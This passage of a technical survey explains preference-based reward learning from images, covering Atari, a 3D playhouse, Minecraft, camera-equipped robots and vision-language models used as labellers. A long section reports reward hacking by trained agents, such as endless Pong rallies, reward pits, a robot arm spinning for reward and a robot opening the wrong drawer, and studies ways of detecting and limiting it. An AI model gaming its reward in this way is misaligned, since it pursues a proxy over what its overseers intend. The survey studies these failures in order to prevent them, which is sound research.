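Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on synthetic labels performed almost equally well up to the last round of labels, at step 190,000. After that, the agents trained on synthetic labels did better, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can no longer guide the agent well once its behaviour gets close to the target. Yet agreement among the people rose between the beginning and the end, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

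If people agree with each other but not with the benchmark, they may have a different idea of the task. One robot that people had taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once. The benchmark's walking task rewards a certain speed and posture, but a viewer may be satisfied with something else. In that case, the lower return reflects this difference as well as a failure to teach the task.

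Keeping only the labels with the most agreement didn't solve the problem. After the first round, agents reached a return of 0.56 in walking with the 100 pairs on which people agreed most, compared with 0.87 with 100 random pairs. This is probably because people agree most on pairs with obvious differences, which leaves the reward model without examples of finer ones.

### Following instructions in a 3D playhouse

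Two clips from the same Atari game are easy to compare because the goal is the same in both. DeepMind also used human feedback to train agents that see a simulated 3D house from a first-person view and follow conversational instructions typed by a person. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that two such episodes were too different to compare. One might show a request to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, and the other a question about the colour of a toy.

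They compared moments within a single episode instead. A rater watched a recording of up to five minutes and clicked wherever the agent made progress or did something wrong. Picking up the tissue roll would earn a positive mark, and dropping it on the floor a negative one. A positive mark between two moments means that the rater prefers the later one. The reward model estimates a value $U$ from everything the agent has seen and heard up to a moment, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability:

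$$P(t' \succ t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(x_{\le t'})-U(x_{\le t}))}}$$

The agent's reward for each step is the change in $U$. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, because the intermediate values cancel. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the tissue roll, as long as the network's output returns to the same value each time.

This took far more labelling than Atari did. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of two people playing together, and the reward model started from the weights this training produced. Copying weights from the agent to the reward model had made training unstable on Atari, but here the agent had already learned to process images before reward learning began.

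Training still needed somebody to give the agent instructions, and no person could give them fast enough. Abramson and colleagues replayed recorded instructions in a copy of the original room and let the agent act freely. The recorded person could not answer questions or react to mistakes, so the agent could learn little about conversation this way.

In live sessions with people, the finished agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time. This was 93 per cent of the rate people achieved in the same role, which implies a human rate of about 96 per cent. The agent did better than agents trained by imitation alone, including one with more than twice as many weights. Reward learning also roughly doubled the success rate at putting one named object next to another. A program checked the results of this task, so the improvement can't be a matter of looking good to the raters.

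Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks. The agents did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people made up. This result supports the use of human labels more clearly than any result in Atari, where the score already describes the goal.

Abramson and colleagues repeated the whole cycle for one task, building a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, used it to collect 66,000 more, and trained again. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored better than people on a set of recorded tower requests. Gains in answering questions were smaller. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters judge what they see at the moment, so an agent may avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback.

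### Minecraft

The BASALT competitions tested learning from human feedback in Minecraft, a game of building and exploring with no overall score. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the organisers described four tasks in words and let teams use any method. The three winning teams used quite different approaches and kinds of human feedback. They performed about equally well overall but did well on different tasks. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset from the project, explains that agents get only the game's images, not the list of surrounding blocks that some other Minecraft agents receive.

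*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that people's comparisons determined the ranking in the 2022 competition through TrueSkill, a rating system for players of games. Teams could choose their own training methods, so the results are weak evidence for learning a reward from clips in particular. They do confirm that nobody has found a better measure of success for such tasks than asking people.

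### Robots with cameras

Human labels are still rare in robotics. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes that most work on human preferences for robots takes its labels from a reward function because of the cost of human labels, apart from small demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. The word "preference" also doesn't always refer to comparisons between clips. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person watches a real robot arm and takes over its controls when necessary, and the system learns only from these interventions.

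Three studies from June and July 2026 used people's choices between recordings to train real robots that see through cameras. The Atari agents practised continuously against the learned reward, but none of these robots did. Doing so would take far too many attempts on a physical machine.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, question whether people should give one overall verdict. For example, a robot might have to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one recording it uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Their labellers name the qualities that matter, such as speed or hygiene, and choose the better recording for each. The reward model takes the quality's name as an additional input, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to each quality separately.

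The policy learns from all recorded attempts, good and bad, together with their scores on each quality. To use it, the operator asks for high scores. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, about five per pair, using 41 labels. For the shorts-folding task, they first judged whether the robot made each fold at all, and later began to care about wrinkles.

On four real tasks, this method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. That lead is much larger than the error in a single result, which can easily be ten points with 20 trials per method. The methods it beat included a policy trained the same way on single overall preferences.

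Asking about separate qualities yields more labels per pair, which could explain some of the lead. Torne and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test in simulation, giving the single-preference method either the same number of pairs or the same number of answers. For sorting two objects into containers, the success rates were 0.84 with separate qualities and 0.79 with the same number of single preferences, a difference within the margin of error. Separate qualities were clearly better when the task required a combination the robot had never seen. In the recordings, the robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right one, and it learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg.

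At the other extreme, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned to lift a banana with 5 human labels and to open a drawer with 10. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 attempts by remote control, half of them successful. Their system used the human labels to label 2,000 and 3,000 more pairs, respectively, and the policy then trained on the recordings. It succeeded more often than policies that copied the recordings or used only the human labels, though each success rate is based on only ten attempts. Five choices convey at most five bits, so nearly all the information the robot used to learn the banana task must have come from the recordings.

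*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used a humanoid robot with two cameras in its head. Its policy was a version of Google's Gemini Robotics, which outsiders can train only by submitting examples. The robot first learned from two hours of remote-controlled demonstrations per task. One expert then compared 100 pairs of recordings, judging them on success, clean grasps, smooth movement and safe contact. A vision-language model proposed 12 sets of step-by-step scores for each recording, and the system trained a reward model on the sets that best matched the expert's choices.

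After each batch of 100 attempts, the system used that model to score short stretches of movement. It compared every stretch with others that had started from a similar-looking situation, marked the top 30 per cent as good and the rest as bad, and submitted everything as new examples. In use, the robot receives the instruction to act in the "good" way. Two such rounds raised its success rates considerably:

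| Task | After demonstrations | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | 93% | 100% |
| Inserting a bottle into a carrier | 70% | 98% |
| Passing a plate from hand to hand | 53% | 96% |

The robot also learned things that nobody had demonstrated. It turned a box to get a better grip before lifting it, and it tried again after missing the carrier with the bottle. When Chen and colleagues kept only the best whole attempts, success on the plate task reached only about 84 per cent, so the failed attempts evidently contained useful movements.

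It is hard to say how much the expert's 100 choices contributed to this. The system had 12 sets of scores for each of the two recordings in a pair, which gave 144 combinations, and it could match the expert whenever at least one combination agreed with the expert's choice. The main experiments vary the robot's policy and how the scores are used in training, but none of them leaves out the human choices.

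## How agents exploit a reward learned from images

The Atari agents trained on learned rewards for 50 million steps, long enough to find images that the reward model scored too highly. An agent that keeps reaching such images collects more and more predicted reward for behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward exploitation, or reward hacking.

### Why training finds the errors

A reward model is most accurate on images like those in its labelled clips. On other images, its output may be too high or too low. The agent seeks out behaviour that leads to overrated images and avoids behaviour that leads to underrated ones, so it may miss something useful.

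This selection can be strong. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest predicted reward will exceed the true reward by about 3.2 on average. If the errors are smaller on labelled behaviours, the behaviour with the highest predicted reward will usually be an unlabelled one.

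Programs that generate images instead of acting in a game also exploit learned rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that image generators trained with many different learned rewards consistently produced high-scoring pictures that looked unrealistic and were full of artifacts.

### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels came from a synthetic labeller, so human error was not the cause.

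The agent's behaviour moves away from what the labels cover, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. For example, an untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and hardly ever wins a point. A reward model trained on such play can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good, and the agent can then avoid every penalty by keeping the rally going endlessly.

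Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game, so these models had been trained on much better play. New agents trained with the frozen models still did much worse in three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

The frozen model had already trained one good agent, but its labels had covered that agent's mistakes. A new agent presumably made different mistakes and produced images that the first never had. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing, because predicted and true rewards agreed less well over 25 steps than over 1,000, and an agent can exploit a slightly mistimed reward. For example, if the model gives reward just before an event that scores points, the agent may repeat the approach without ever scoring.

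When the reward model kept learning, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. They concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback during training effectively prevents this exploitation in Atari games.

Training on a frozen reward can still work. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from 12 ranked recordings per game, then trained agents on it without further labels. The agents beat the best recording in seven of eight games, although most recordings showed weak play. The exception was Hero, where they scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best recording. In Pong, the learned reward again favoured long games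 without a clear winner.

Their Q\*bert agent repeatedly lured Coily, the snake that chases the player, off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. It averaged about 32,000 points, compared with 800 for the best recording. The trick resembles an exploit, but the game does award points for it. The learned reward was poor at predicting scores for play better than the recordings, so the result was probably partly luck.

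### What a labeller has to notice

New labels can correct an exploit only if it appears in the clips. Late in the 2018 runs, the labeller received about five pairs, or ten clips, per 100,000 steps. If an exploit fills 1 per cent of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of ten random clips shows it is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.10$$

If it fills 20 per cent, the chance is 0.89. So labellers tend to see an exploit only once the agent relies on it, which fits the temporary drops in score.

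The labeller also has to recognise the exploit. An endless Pong rally looks like competent play in a 1.7-second clip, which doesn't show how long the rally has lasted. A labeller comparing two such clips rates them as equal. The labels count against rallying only when a rally is compared with a clip of the agent winning a point, and an agent that never scores produces no new clips of that kind.

Some exploits look like success to the viewer. For example, the robot hand hovered in front of the object, a failure that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes to people watching from a single perspective.

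The frozen reward models in the 2018 experiment evidently came from runs with synthetic labels, because Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs for each game and had only one run per game with a full set of human labels. A program produces synthetic labels from the game score, so it will not label an exploit as good play if the clip includes the points won or lost. The experiment is good evidence that accurate labels on new behaviour limit exploitation in Atari, but weaker evidence that human labels do, because it does not test whether people notice exploits.

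### Labels that teach the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a reward model that fits the labels well. The 2018 contractors rewarded hitting the ball in Pong and Breakout, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The written guide from 2017 may have contributed to this in Breakout, since it lists hitting the ball with the paddle before breaking the blocks.

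In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Standing still earns no points, but in a short clip it looks better than dying.

The contractors' preference for clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction also backfired. It produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. A likely reason is that the reward model scores each image without any record of where the agent has already been. Someone who prefers a clip of the character walking towards a ladder wants it to climb the ladder and move on, but the agent can go back and repeat the walk to earn the same reward again.

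Rewarding progress worked better in Enduro, because an agent that keeps gaining on the car ahead eventually passes it, which is the goal.

More labels help if the labeller would reject the exploit on seeing it, but make matters worse if the labeller prefers it. The agents trained with human labels did poorly in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge even though people kept providing new labels. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the labellers' goal and the game's, and do not count it as persistent reward hacking. Their conclusion about continued labelling therefore applies only to mistakes in the reward model, not to cases where people reward the wrong behaviour.

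### Features that accompany success

Even when every label is correct, an irrelevant feature of the clips may be correlated with success. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robots and exact quantities instead of images. They trained each reward model on 52,326 synthetic comparisons, far more than a person could give. In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

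| Task | Accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the agent trained on the true reward did. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, not in the agent's training.

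In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, which hardly mattered at ordinary speeds. The agent spun faster than in any training example, which turned this small error into a large predicted reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for moving the spoon back, and the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

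When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant quantities, such as joint speeds, from the reaching task's input, performance improved drastically. This is harder to do with images, because an image shows the arm's position together with everything else in the scene. Images probably offer many more accidental cues, but these experiments cannot show how much more often a pixel-based reward model would rely on them.

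Tien and colleagues tried two other remedies, and both failed. The first penalised the agent for behaviour unlike the training data, using a second network to measure the difference. The agent apparently exploited errors in that network too, and its performance got worse. The second, tried only in a preliminary test, was to collect labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The agent still performed poorly, even though the reward model continued to predict held-out labels very well. A program that knew the true reward gave these labels, so the Atari result evidently does not hold for every task.

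Choosing the comparisons more carefully may help keep a reward model from rewarding features that only coincide with success. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds, without images, that deliberately include such coincidences. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever the agent moves. Successful recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water wherever the agent is.

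Their method selects the most informative recordings and places them in a single ranking, from which many more comparisons can be inferred. It failed in 2 of 25 runs and the ordinary method failed in 6 of 25, a difference that could be due to chance. In another test, the ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as theirs was with 300. Both tests used fixed recordings and a labeller that made few mistakes.

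### Inspecting the learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, looked for such shortcuts in reward models that take images as input. They trained the networks on the true reward instead of human preferences, which should make the learned rewards more accurate. For the Atari games, they blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. The result is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the predicted reward.

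In Breakout, the most important part of the image was usually the ball. In Seaquest, it was the score display, which had been left visible. Seaquest updates its display at the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward from a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help the network. The result supports the decision to black out the score in the 2017 experiments.

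Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier but not useless. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 540 without the display and 712 with it. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the reward model may not have caused the drop.

Michaud and colleagues found a stranger rule in a small grid world, where the agent earns a reward of 1 by moving onto a goal square. The saliency map suggested that the reward network used only the image after the move. When they tested this by deleting the goal square from the image, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached the goal. It had apparently learned to give a reward whenever the goal was not visible, which is normally correct because the agent covers the goal on arrival.

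Agents trained on this reward still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals. But if the world contained an object that erased the goals, an agent would earn more of the learned reward by going to that object. Saliency maps show what affects the predicted reward, but they don't show what an agent will do to increase it, and Michaud and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) similarly found that saliency maps of Atari agents are better suited to suggesting explanations than to establishing them.

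### Uncertainty as a warning

Bayesian REX, which collects many reward functions compatible with the same preferences, offers another way to detect exploitation. Brown and colleagues used it to evaluate a BeamRider agent that did nothing. The agent scored no points but survived until the emulator stopped after almost 100,000 steps. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players, probably because the learned rewards gave a little for every step survived. But the reward functions disagreed widely. At the fifth percentile, a pessimistic estimate, the idle agent's predicted return was −1,557 and that player's was 31.5.

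The same warning was misleading in Breakout. The table shows predicted returns before and after Brown and colleagues added two recordings to the original ranking, one of the strong agent at the top and one of the idle agent at the bottom.

| Agent | Game score | Average, before | Fifth percentile, before | Average, after | Fifth percentile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
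| Strong agent trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Agent that never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the strong agent looked riskiest, probably because it broke upper rows of bricks that the play in the recordings had never reached. Uncertainty shows only that behaviour is unfamiliar, so someone still has to watch it to judge whether it is bad. In this case, two well-chosen recordings were enough to correct the reward.

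### When success and exploitation rise together

When predicted reward rises but the agent never succeeds, the mismatch is an obvious warning. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, an agent trained on a vision-language model's scores earned rising predicted reward but never learned to assemble a nut. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that is harder to notice because the agent also gets better at its task.

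In one experiment, a simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores eight camera frames against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent. Wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot failed but opened the upper drawer further, rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent of attempts. When the simulator's own record of task completion served as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

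The usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. If outcome $k$ initially has frequency $p_k$ and always receives the score $r_k$, its frequency under the best policy is

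$$p'_k=\frac{p_k e^{r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.75 and other failures 0.2, with initial frequencies of 17, 14 and 69 per cent. With $\beta=0.5$, the frequencies become 34, 25 and 41 per cent. Wrong-drawer failures increase although they score lower than successes, because they mostly replace failures that score much lower still.

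The formula suggests checking before training whether a suspect outcome scores higher than the outcomes it would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube. The initial policy chose cubes by position, so wrong-cube stacks replaced correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. Training raised these stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

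They also found a fix that needs no labels. Before Robometer scores an attempt, the simulator redraws the frames so that every object not named in the instruction is back in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looks like progress. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points. The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training on the original scores, but only to 10.8 per cent after training on scores from the redrawn frames.

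Redrawing the frames requires a simulator and a task in which the other objects should stay where they are. The check requires somebody to think of the suspect outcome and find examples of it in the initial policy's behaviour. It would not have caught the endless Pong rallies, because an untrained agent cannot keep the ball in play for long.

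## Vision-language models that judge the images in the person's place

Robometer is a vision-language model that works without a person comparing clips of the task, though a robot trained on its scores learned to open the wrong drawer. A vision-language model can replace the person fairly easily because, in the 2017 method, a contractor received two clips and a written guide and answered with a key press. The model can take similar input and give the same kind of answer, so the rest of the training loop can stay the same. A language model without vision would first need each situation described in words, which is hard to do for something like a crumpled cloth.

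Early attempts scored single images instead of comparing pairs. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives a picture and its caption similar lists. The agent's reward was the similarity between the current image and a sentence such as "The drawer is opened." These rewards were noisy, and researchers often had to retrain the model for each task.

### RL-VLM-F

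*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to compare images instead. The user writes one phrase describing the goal, such as "to straighten the blue rope". While the agent practises, the system stores images of the scene and periodically draws random pairs of them. For each pair, it asks the model what each image shows and whether the two differ in how well they achieve the goal. A second prompt repeats these questions with the model's answers and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the answers are inconclusive or report no difference.

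The system discards the pairs marked −1 and trains a reward network on the others with the Bradley-Terry loss. The agent then learns as in PEBBLE. Because the −1 label covers both ties and "can't tell", the system also discards ties, which helped to train the reward model in 2017.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-World tasks with a robot arm, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling. Google's Gemini Pro gave the labels for every task except folding the cloth, where it did poorly and the team used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead. The method did better on every task than rewards from CLIP or from a similar model, BLIP-2, which solved only the pole task. It also matched or beat training on synthetic labels from the benchmark's own reward on every task except folding the cloth, for which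 a usage quota limited the team to 500 comparisons.

Asking the model to score single images from 0 to 1 also worked less well than asking it to compare images. In the drawer task, most of the scores were 0, and the reward network apparently learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparisons therefore seem to suit these models for much the same reason they suit people.

The experiments were easier than the task a robot with only a camera would face. The reward network received images, but the agent learned from exact positions. In the Meta-World tasks, the gripper started close to the object, the camera pointed at it, and the simulator made the robot transparent so it would not block the view. The method also used up to 20,000 comparisons per Meta-World task, several times the number of human labels in an Atari run.

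### How often the labels are right

Wang and colleagues found more correct labels than incorrect ones on all their tasks. Most of the errors were on pairs of similar images, which people would also have trouble judging. Later studies reported how often the models were right, where guessing would be right about half the time. *VLM-AR3L* tested several models on 100 pairs of images per task. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested two small models that run on a single graphics processor, using 10,000 comparisons per task. Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *VARP*, measured accuracy on pairs with nearly identical final images.

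| Study | Model | Tasks | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Six control and robot tasks | 70–91% |
| VLM-AR3L | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Four Minecraft tasks | 76–82% |
| VLM-AR3L | GPT-4.1 nano | All ten tasks | 60–81% |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4o | Robot arm, similar final images | 68% |
| Müller and Kudenko | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | Three kitchen tasks | 60–75% |
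| Müller and Kudenko | Ovis2, 16 billion weights | Four robot-arm tasks | 48–59% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024, and the other models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

Some of the errors come from a bias towards the second image, which would be odd in a person. Ovis2 received every pair in both orders, so it should have picked the second image about half the time. It did so in at least 80 per cent of cases on all four tasks, and in 94 per cent on window opening. Because the system draws its pairs in random order, this bias favours good and bad images about equally. It obscures the useful signal but doesn't consistently push the reward in the wrong direction.

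A label is "correct" here if it agrees with a rule the experimenters chose. Müller and Kudenko describe a pair of images in which one robot has a firm grip on the handle but has hardly moved the door, while the other has moved the door further but lost its grip. Their rule ranks the door's position first, but a person who cared more about control could reasonably choose the image with the firm grip.

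### What a single image leaves out

Almost all of these systems compare single images, which leaves out speed and the order of events. Work from 2026 with general-purpose models still has this limitation. *VLM-AR3L*, from July, uses single images because judgements of several images or of video remain less reliable in complex scenes, and Müller and Kudenko leave short videos to future work.

Singh and colleagues show some of the robot's movement in a still picture by drawing the path of its hand over the final image, in a line that darkens from bright yellow as time passes. For pairs with nearly identical endings, this raised label accuracy from 68 to 84 per cent. The line shows detours and the direction of travel, but not how an object moved or how hard the robot pushed. Drawing it also requires knowing the hand's position and the camera's exact placement.

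VARP also changes how the reward model learns, by adding a second term to its loss:

$$L_{\text{agent}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The average is over the current policy's own trajectories, and λ sets the term's weight. Singh and colleagues intend the term to stop the reward model from overrating unsuccessful behaviour. But as written, minimising it raises the predicted reward of whatever the agent currently does, good or bad, and only the preference labels counteract this. With both the drawn paths and this term, success on three robot-arm tasks rose from below 50 per cent to around 80 per cent. The separate test of the term used labels from a program, so it does not show how the term works when a vision-language model makes labelling mistakes.

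*VLM-AR3L* recovers some information about the order of images by training two networks on the same labels. One scores single images, as in RL-VLM-F. The other receives the current image and the one from 16 steps earlier, and gives a reward of 1 if the scene has improved, −1 if it has got worse and 0 if the answer depends on which image is presented first. The agent's reward is the average of the two outputs, once both are scaled to the same range.

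The second network can express goals that a score for single images cannot. Suppose an agent should keep running clockwise past points A, B and C. Progress means that B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C, which is impossible if each point has one fixed score. In a test of this kind, only the relative reward led to learning. But because the rewards around a closed loop need not sum to zero, an agent might also collect reward by going in circles when nobody wants it to.

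Both *VLM-AR3L* and RL-VLM-F solved all six of the simpler tasks. In Minecraft, with Gemini 2.0 Flash labelling for both, *VLM-AR3L* had a success rate of 95 per cent for milking a cow, compared with 50 per cent for RL-VLM-F, and 85 per cent for fighting a spider, compared with 53 per cent. *VLM-AR3L* did better in all four Minecraft tasks, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each figure comes from the best checkpoints of only three runs, with five attempts each, and RL-VLM-F's results varied widely between runs.

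### Ranking several images at once

A person would find it tiring to rank thousands of groups of images, but a model can do it in one query per group. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images by progress. They trained the reward network with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward of the image in place $k$, the probability of the whole ranking is

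$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

For three images with predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two images, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

A ranking of five images could carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a pair. The table gives average success rates over five runs, with four rankings or comparisons in each round of training. The oracle is a reference agent, presumably trained with the benchmark's own reward.

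| Labels | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F's two prompts | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings show no reliable advantage. Many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 points, and the best group size differs between tasks. Katkuri and colleagues also tried splitting each ranking into pairs and using the ordinary loss, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. The extra information in a ranking may help little if the model guesses the order of images that look alike.

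The gap from the oracle on two of the tasks is much clearer, even though Katkuri and colleagues had picked tasks that suit the method. They tried several tasks and camera positions because the models they tested were sensitive to the view and had particular trouble with grasping. In a preliminary test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the labeller, the robot never succeeded at a simple reaching task.

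### Making wrong labels less harmful

Müller and Kudenko accept that a small model will often be wrong and limit what its errors can do. They train a network on the labels as in RL-VLM-F, but use its output as a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. The agent receives the task's own reward plus the change in potential:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

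Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Müller and Kudenko set the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. However bad the labels are, they can only slow learning and cannot change which policy is best.

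They tested this by replacing the model with a program that gave a fixed share of wrong answers in a door-opening task. Labels began to speed up learning at about 60 per cent accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the agents started slowly but still learned the task. By contrast, when Müller and Kudenko simply added RL-VLM-F's reward to the task's own reward, it interfered with learning in three of five tasks.

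This protection depends on the task's own reward, which in the experiments was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position. It therefore requires an existing way to detect success. The table-cleaning robot that motivated learning from comparisons has no such signal, so the labels have to define the goal as well as speed up learning.

### Asking a person about the uncertain pairs

A model can also label most pairs and leave the rest to the person. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) does this with LIV, a CLIP-style model adapted to robotics. LIV scores how well each image in a 50-step clip matches the task description, and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred. This method uses whole clips but still ignores the order of the images, so a clip played backwards gets the same total.

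The system then sorts the labels by RIME's rule. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the reward model and reverses those that the reward model gives a probability below one in a thousand. It may ask the person to label the pairs in between. The person's answers also train small layers added to LIV, and these layers learn at the same time to infer the robot's action from two successive images.

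On five Meta-World tasks, 1,000 outside labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. When LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a window before learning to open one, 500 were enough. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* extends the method to eight tasks and calls it ROVED. ROVED needed 50 to 80 per cent fewer outside labels than PEBBLE, and up to 90 per cent fewer after adapting to a related task. LIV's labels alone did not lead to meaningful success.

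These savings may not have been measured with human labels. Ghosh and colleagues call the outside labels human feedback but describe no annotators, and the description of the ROVED experiments mentions only an oracle. If a program answered from the true reward, as is usual on this benchmark, its labels on the uncertain pairs were perfect. People make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so the savings with real people could be smaller. The agents and reward networks in both studies also received exact states, and only LIV used the images.

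The outside labeller can also be a large vision-language model. With Gemini 1.5 Pro in that role, ROVED matched or outperformed RL-VLM-F while using 10,000 queries instead of 20,000. Each query to Gemini took about five seconds, at least as long as contractors took on average to compare two clips in 2017. LIV took under a hundredth of a second. Running 20,000 Gemini queries in sequence would take nearly 28 hours, although no person would need to be present.

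### Reward models trained on robot videos

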